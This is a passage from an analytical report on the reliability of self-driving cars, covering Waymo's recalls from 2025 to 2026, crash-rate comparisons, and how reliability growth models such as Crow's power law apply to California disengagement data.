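According to the filing, the repaired software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying still for a bus. Engineers could have made this change by writing a rule or by retraining a model on examples of buses, and the filing doesn't say which they did. The case therefore shows how hard it is to confirm a repair in a deployed driving system, but not how much new training data such a repair takes.

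### Other recalls

Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026.

| Filed | Vehicles | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates and chains | Software improved in stages until November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software fix in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy in development |
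| June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving into freeway construction zones | Software fix and other changes in June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a final remedy in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responding wrongly to people directing traffic by hand | Software fix by 6 November 2026 |

The number of recalls is a poor measure of how often the cars fail. A recall depends on what the regulator asks about and what the company decides to report, and one recall can cover a single incident or a dozen. Recall filings are more useful for working out when faults occurred.

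The school-bus recall covers only software released between August and November 2025, because an update created the problem. The recalls for gates, flooding and construction zones cover software going back to March 2022. Those problems were older and took time to appear or to repair.

Collisions with gates and chains took the longest to address. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 of them between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo had noticed the problem before NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. It improved the software in several steps, ending with a release that reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, two years after the first listed collision. Waymo says the final release significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but the filing gives no rate before or after it.

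The flooding recall followed one event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from places and conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This kind of repair needs no training examples, because it reduces failures by reducing the cars' exposure to floods, without improving how the model handles them.

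The recall about hand signals followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Engineers might have tested for officers directing traffic without thinking to test for one who is briefly hidden. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving contains "a million more what-ifs" of this social kind, and that companies will have to solve them as they come up.

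### Closed freeway lanes

The June and November recalls over freeways were for almost the same failure. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing them. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of one.

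Waymo restricted freeway driving and reported the recall on 12 June, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and its remote assistance. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

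Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In a separate incident the next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were weaving across a San Francisco freeway to slow the traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective actions (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. It was the second halt to its California freeway rides that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

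This is stronger evidence of a lasting weakness than the school-bus case, because 11 incidents followed within five months of a repair aimed at the same kind of scene. The November failures may have a different cause, though. Waymo attributes them to "unusual circumstances", and the new recall includes its sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not. Construction zones also vary. Crews can close a lane with cones, barrels, signs, parked trucks or a police car, and a repair for some of these might not help with the others.

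The incidents came in clusters. The 13 in spring happened on three days, and the three on 9 November involved a single closure. All the cars run similar software, so a closure that confuses one will probably confuse the next. The spring incidents are therefore closer to three independent failures than to 13 for estimating how often the cars misread a closure. Because a few confusing closures produce most of the incidents, a team can easily mistake a few quiet months for a successful repair.

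### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats from September 2026. When it announced the school-bus recall in December 2025, it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Both comparisons are the company's own, and their accuracy depends on how well the human benchmark matches the roads where Waymo drives.

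The two figures don't form a trend, because one covers serious crashes of all kinds and the other covers only injuries to pedestrians. Even comparable figures would need careful reading, because an improvement of five percentage points, from 90% fewer crashes to 95% fewer, halves the crash rate.

Serious crashes are also too rare to show yearly changes clearly. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove in a year, and Waymo's cars had two, that would be 95% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 82% fewer to more than 99% fewer. If the cars had four crashes the following year over the same distance, the estimate would drop to 90%, and chance could easily explain the difference. A company can therefore be confident that its cars are much safer than human drivers long before it can tell whether they are still improving.

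Crash rates also depend on the mix of roads. Freeways have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets, so adding freeway rides lowers the average rate even if the software hasn't changed, and suspending them raises it. A useful yearly series would compare rates separately for each road type.

### A low average with a stubborn failure

Self-driving cars can have a good crash record and still fail repeatedly near school buses. Most of the miles that determine the crash rate include no school bus, and usually nobody is hurt when a car passes a stopped bus. None of the 12 citations in the autumn of 2025 involved a collision, so those incidents did not add to the crash rate.

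Suppose a fleet illegally passes stopped school buses 80 times per 100 million miles, and one in 1,000 of those passes injures a child. These passes would add 0.08 injury crashes to the 5 the fleet has from all other causes over the same distance. Eliminating the failure would lower the injury crash rate by less than 2%, too little to measure. Engineers who chose repairs by their effect on this rate would fix the failure very late, although most people would consider it urgent.

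A safety team needs to know how often its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus when they meet one. Waymo has not published how many stopped buses its cars have met. If they met one every 5,000 miles, the 12 citations would correspond to about one for every 240 buses. If they met one every 50,000 miles, it would be one for every 24. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't include the figures.

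As a fleet grows, a rare failure becomes more visible even if the failure rate per car is constant. Waymo's fleet grew from 3,067 cars in the December 2025 recall to 4,488 in November 2026, which would produce about 46% more incidents at the same rate per car. Waymo reportedly plans to increase its fleet to 20,000, according to a headline carried with Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It would then have to cut the rate per car by more than three quarters to keep the number of incidents from rising.

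### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, where one nine means a system works 90% of the time, two nines 99%, and three nines 99.9%. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy, who had led Tesla's AI team, said as a rule of thumb that every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and he estimated that Tesla had gone through two or three in his about five years there.

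Each added nine of reliability divides the failure rate by ten, so if every nine takes equal work, the failure rate falls exponentially with work. He estimated that Tesla's failure rate halved about every six to nine months. The table compares his rule with the power laws researchers have measured for data, counting the first nine as one unit of work or data.

| Reliability | Equal work per nine | Data needed, α = 0.5 | Data needed, α = 0.25 |
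|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The columns are compatible because work and data are different things. Karpathy was describing the work of a whole team, which besides collecting data also finds new types of failure, changes the model, improves labels and adds computing power. If the team's supply of useful data grew tenfold every year, a power law with α = 0.5 would add a nine of reliability every two years, and each nine would seem to the engineers to take the same amount of work.

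No fleet can keep growing like that for long. Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. At α = 0.5, another nine of reliability from data alone would take 10 billion miles, the distance Musk named for Tesla. At late-2025 mileage per car, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 14 years to drive that far. If reliability does keep gaining nines at a steady pace, most of the improvement will have to come from something other than more miles.

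Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theory of the long tail implies a far greater need for data. In their heavy-tailed example, where α is 0.1, one more nine would take 10 billion times as much data. Neither claim is based on measurements. Karpathy's rule is a practitioner's recollection, and he was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained.

The effort needed to add another nine of reliability also depends on what engineers are willing to give up. Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways, which stopped them from entering closed freeway lanes almost immediately without improving the model. Returning them to freeways in California will take more work, because Waymo has to show the state that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely.

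## Comparison with reliability growth in hardware and software

Engineers were measuring how quickly repairs made machines more reliable decades before the first data engines. They test a prototype, fix what breaks, test it again, and plot failures against test time. The curve often follows a power law, as most learning curves do. If both power laws come from a long tail of faults that occur at different rates, records from jet engines and missiles could give some idea of how the gains from repairing a driving model will shrink.

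### Duane's line and Crow's model

In 1964 an engineer named Duane noticed a pattern in test records for equipment that included hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to a guide from SaRS, a British society for safety and reliability engineers. He calculated each item's mean time between failures by dividing its total test time by the number of failures so far. On logarithmic axes, this mean rose in a straight line as testing went on. The slope of the line is called the growth slope. With a slope of 0.5, quadrupling the test time doubles the mean time between failures.

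Duane's line made no allowance for chance. In 1974 Crow gave it a statistical form, in which failures arrive at random but at a rate that changes as testing continues:

N(t) = λt^b

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures by test time t, λ sets the scale, and b sets the shape. The failure rate is the derivative, λb·t^(b−1). If b is 1, the rate is constant and repairs are not lowering it. If b is below 1, the rate falls, and the growth slope is 1−b. The model is now standard for systems that engineers repair instead of replacing. HBK's *Practical methods for analyzing the reliability of repairable systems* credits Crow with first applying it to data from several systems at once.

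The model also gives the current mean time between failures, which at any point in a test is 1/b times the average up to that point. When b is 0.5, the system now runs twice as long between failures as it has on average, because the average includes the early period when failures were more frequent.

### Estimating b from eight failures

Suppose engineers test a pump for 1,000 hours and fix each fault as it appears. The pump fails at 10, 35, 90, 150, 260, 400, 610 and 850 hours. The usual estimate of b is the value that makes these failure times most probable:

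b = n / [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + ... + ln(T/t_n)]

Here n is the number of failures, t₁ to t_n are the failure times, and T is the length of the test. The eight logarithms range from 4.61 for the failure at 10 hours to 0.16 for the one at 850 hours, and sum to about 15.2. So b is 8/15.2, or about 0.53, and the growth slope is about 0.47. The scale λ is n/T^b, or about 0.21.

The failure rate at the end of the test is b·n/T, which is one failure every 237 hours. The average over the whole test was one every 125 hours. Halving the failure rate again would mean extending the test to about 4.3 times its current length, which is another 3,300 hours.

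That forecast is very uncertain because it is based on only eight failures. The 95% confidence interval for b runs from 0.23 to 0.95. The next halving takes about 2.5 times the test time so far if b is 0.23, and roughly a million times if b is 0.95.

### Typical slopes and known weaknesses

The US Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (MIL-HDBK-189C, 2011) lists growth slopes from past programmes. The last column of the table follows from the medians.

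| Type of system | Median slope | Range | Test time needed to halve the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use systems, such as missiles | 0.47 | 0.27–0.64 | 4.4 times |
| Systems measured by time or distance | 0.32 | 0.23–0.53 | 8.7 times |

The handbook calls it unrealistic to expect a slope of 0.5 for every system, as Duane did. It treats the slope as a measure of risk, so a programme that needs a much steeper slope than similar programmes have achieved will probably miss its target.

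The formula behaves badly at both ends of a test. At the start, it gives an infinite failure rate. Planners avoid this by using a constant rate for the first phase of testing. Later on, the formula has no ceiling, so a plan can reach any reliability at all on paper if it allows enough test time. The handbook therefore recommends checking the plan against a limit it calls the growth potential:

growth potential = M / (1 − m·d)

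M is the initial mean time between failures, m is the share of the initial failure rate that engineers intend to fix, and d is the average fraction of a fault's failure rate that a fix removes. Engineers might leave some faults unfixed because they come from bought-in parts. If m is 0.9 and d is 0.7, the mean time between failures can never exceed 2.7M, however long the test lasts.

This limit applies well to data repairs because they are often partial. Luo and colleagues' five rounds of training removed about 61% of ReCogDrive's error on hidden pedestrians. If a company achieved the same reduction on every kind of failure and never returned to any of them, its failure rate would fall by a factor of about 2.6 and no further.

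A smooth curve also assumes that engineers fix faults as they appear. But they often save fixes for the end of a test phase, so reliability stays level and then jumps. The Department of Defense's handbook warns that delayed fixes tend to work less well because less testing remains to reveal fixes that failed or added new faults. Companies similarly bundle changes into each release of a retrained model, so a fleet's reliability should improve in steps.

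Finally, planned reliability growth may not happen. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) reports that the U.S. Department of Defense often fields systems before anyone has shown that they are reliable enough, because it sees deploying new technology as urgent.

### Repairing each scenario at its first failure

Long tails can produce Crow's curve. Suppose a car mishandles every scenario the first time it meets it, and engineers then repair that scenario completely. The number of failures by time t equals the number of different scenarios the car has met. If scenario frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent s, the coverage argument puts that number at about t^(1/s). So

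N(t) ∝ t^(1/s)

which is Crow's model with b = 1/s. The failure rate then falls as t^(−(s−1)/s), so the growth slope is (s−1)/s, the same as the learning-curve exponent from coverage alone. The table gives the expected results for an endless list of scenarios.

| Situations met | Failures so far, s = 2 | Current failure rate, s = 2 | Failures so far, s = 1.25 | Current failure rate, s = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
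| 10,000 | 138 | 0.69% | 2,150 | 17% |
| 1 million | 1,380 | 0.069% | 85,500 | 6.8% |
| 100 million | 13,800 | 0.0069% | 3.4 million | 2.7% |

The slope of 0.5 for s = 2 is near the top of the handbook's range for systems measured by time or distance, and the slope of 0.2 for s = 1.25 is just below the bottom. The median for those systems, 0.32, corresponds to an s of about 1.5.

The result holds under some less generous assumptions. If each fix works only half the time and s is 2, the car fails about 1.4 times as often at every stage, but the slope stays at 0.5. If engineers need ten failures of a scenario before they can repair it, the car eventually fails about 3.5 times as often, with the same slope. Under Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model of training noise, the slopes would halve to 0.25 and 0.1, which are at or below the low end of the hardware range.

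Some learning curves have slopes similar to those of hardware reliability growth curves. Hestness and colleagues' exponents for images and speech ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, well inside the handbook's ranges. Their exponents for translation and next-word prediction, 0.13 and 0.07, were far below those ranges, as was the 0.19 that Zheng and colleagues measured for planned driving paths. The overlap for images is consistent with a shared cause but doesn't establish one, since other mechanisms also produce power laws and the two kinds of curve measure different things.

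### Where the comparison fails

Crow's curve is plotted against test time, while a learning curve is plotted against the number of training examples. A fleet may drive ten times as far while the engineers only double the training set, because most of the new driving is uneventful. If error falls with an exponent of 0.5 in training examples, it would then fall with an exponent of only about 0.15 in miles. Conversely, engineers who generate training scenes in simulation can improve the car without adding any miles, which makes the exponent in miles look larger.

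The vertical axis of a learning curve usually shows average loss on a fixed test, and this average can fall while rare failures persist. Crow's curve counts failures in use and weights them equally, so a gentle takeover at a confusing junction counts as much as a near-collision. A learning curve also compares separate models trained on different amounts of data, while Crow's curve follows a single system as it changes.

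A software patch usually changes one behaviour, whereas retraining changes many. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest treating each retraining as a repair with its own version number and comparing failure counts before and after. They also warn that any change to the model can invalidate the evidence collected on the previous version.

These side effects can raise or lower the failure rate. Training on a construction worker's stop sign may also teach the car to obey a crossing guard's before it has ever encountered one, which would make the failure rate fall faster than in the model where engineers repair one scenario at a time. But an update can also cause regressions, as Waymo's August 2025 release did near school buses. If each release removes the faults added by the previous one but adds new faults that cause one failure per 100,000 miles, the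 failure rate can never fall below that level, even though every fault gets fixed.

Crow's model also assumes that the system keeps facing the same conditions. Suppose a fleet fails 0.05 times per 1,000 miles in a familiar city and 0.2 times in a new one. If a quarter of its driving moves to the new city, its overall rate rises from 0.05 to about 0.09. Anyone looking only at the overall rate would wrongly conclude that the software had got worse.

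A new generation of vehicles or models can restart the curve. The handbook allows engineers to begin a new curve only if the test conditions introduce a new set of failures, or if the engineering effort amounts to a new programme. A move to another city or a new sensor system could qualify. Without such a rule, a team could begin a new curve whenever the old one flattened, and each curve would show good early progress even if the system never became more reliable.

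### Fitting growth models to California's test reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, which occur when the system fails or the safety driver has to take over to keep the car safe. Companies also report how far each car drove each month, so the reports are one of the few public records of both failures and amount of use.

*Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) compares two models from software engineering, using records from Waymo (1.4 million miles since 2014) and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company (141,000 miles since 2015). In the Musa–Okumoto model, each failure found and fixed is expected to lower the failure rate by the same percentage. The Gompertz model is an S-shaped curve that levels off at a fixed total number of failures.

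Musa–Okumoto fitted both companies' records better, with a typical error of about 2.5 disengagements for each, compared with 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise under Gompertz. When Merkel fitted the models to only the first two-thirds of the months, the Gompertz fit failed. Musa–Okumoto forecast the remaining months reasonably well, though it predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise. The fits look more impressive than they are because they used cumulative totals, which rise fairly smoothly even when monthly rates vary widely.

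The Musa–Okumoto model is much more optimistic than a long tail would justify. Over a long test, its failure rate falls in proportion to 1/t, a growth slope of 1, so halving the rate takes only a doubling of the total distance. Under Zipf's law, the slope stays below 1 for any value of s. Merkel did not test Crow's power law. The data also stopped well before either company's cars were reliable enough to drive without a person on board, so the model's better fit over that range is weak evidence about the rarest failures.

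Merkel also lists reasons why California miles are a poor measure of effort. Waymo was testing on a private track and in simulation, and it was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, where companies did not have to report disengagements. Test conditions probably also became harder over time.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied several growth models to disengagements and concludes that nobody can choose the best model for a given car in advance, because outsiders know too little about how the car learns. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) studied 51 months of Waymo data and improved the models' forecasts by correcting for errors in earlier ones. It also warns that the disengagement rate doesn't indicate how safe the cars are.

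### Four companies over two years

From December 2017, companies had to report the exact date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed the next two years for four companies, adjusting for how far each car drove. Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2026 using the cleaned files in DR-AIR, a public collection described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025). The rates in the table are disengagements per 1,000 miles from Hong and colleagues' fitted curves. The monthly changes are Pan and colleagues' estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

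| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Rate at start | Rate at end | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | about 0.1 | about 0.05 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | 0.2 | about 0.05 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 10 | about 0.1 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall, but Pan and colleagues found clear improvement only at Cruise and Pony AI. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as chance alone would produce, and after allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish its downward trend from no change. Such variation could arise when one confusing closure stops several cars, or when the mix of routes changes.

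Pony AI's improvement is also uncertain. All its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day, so the starting rate of 10 is based on very little driving. Zoox drove the least of the four, so its flat trend is uncertain too.

The choice of growth model mattered little. Hong and colleagues compared Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull curves. The Weibull curve, like Gompertz, levels off at a fixed total, so it differs from Crow's power law despite the similar name. Gompertz fitted best for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI and Musa–Okumoto for Zoox, though Gompertz's advantage over Musa–Okumoto was negligible for Waymo. A flexible curve with no fixed shape fitted Waymo and Pony AI much better than any of the three, so their progress was less regular than the standard models assume.

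The cumulative miles in Merkel's data give a rough growth slope. Over the two years, Cruise's total distance in California grew about tenfold, from 141,000 to 1.42 million miles, while its disengagement rate fell by about three quarters, a slope of 0.6. Waymo's total distance roughly tripled while its rate about halved, which gives a similar slope, though Pan and colleagues' interval for Waymo includes zero improvement.

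A slope of 0.6 is steeper than the handbook's range for systems measured by time or distance, and would correspond to an s of 2.5. But California miles probably understate Cruise's effort. If its total effort, including simulation and other testing, had grown a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the slope would be 0.3. So we can't tell from the public data how heavy the tail of driving failures is.

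Crash records don't support a steep slope either. According to Merkel, Favarò and colleagues found that Waymo's crashes accumulated in a straight line with distance, as they would if b were 1. Merkel objects that safety drivers had probably prevented many crashes and that other drivers caused some of the rest.

### What changed at Waymo in 2021

In longer records, the improvement reverses. King, a statistician at the software company JMP who had worked with Hong and colleagues, fitted Crow's power law to Waymo's monthly disengagements up to 2022 in a talk published in March 2024. King let b change between periods, and it was mostly below 1 until 2021, meaning that disengagements were becoming less frequent, and then rose above 1. In the simplest version, with a single change, the fleet had reached about five days between disengagements before the change and fell back to about a day and a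 half after it.

The vehicle identification numbers suggest why. Cars with a new prefix appeared around 2021 and had many disengagements that Waymo attributed to software, which it rarely gave as the cause for older cars. By late 2022 the new cars were improving. King concluded that Waymo had introduced a new series of vehicles and was fixing their early faults, though a change in how Waymo classified causes could explain part of the difference. The power-law fit also counted disengagements per month, not per mile, so extra driving by a larger fleet would raise b even if the cars' reliability stayed the same.

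Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, examined Waymo's test cars from the same period and separated disengagements by cause. For cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021, software disengagements rose at first and then fell significantly after about six months. A power law fitted these data poorly because it can't rise and then fall.

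Disengagements caused by perception, where the car's sensing system failed to detect objects accurately, did not become less frequent. After about 100 days of use, the rate stayed almost constant at roughly one per car every four years. When plotted against distance, the rate rose, especially beyond 18,000 miles per car.

One would expect this difference if engineers can remove ordinary software bugs more easily than faults in a learned perception system. But the evidence is thin. Jäger and colleagues relied on Waymo's own labels for the causes, and cars that had driven further may also have been driving in harder places. Waymo's reports don't give software versions, so they had to assume that all the cars in the software group ran the same version. Merkel had asked for companies to report the fleet's total distance at each disengagement, and Pan and colleagues want each failure recorded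 with its severity, the software version and the repair that followed. With those records, an outsider could check whether a particular retraining reduced a particular kind of failure, and how many miles of driving were needed to tell.
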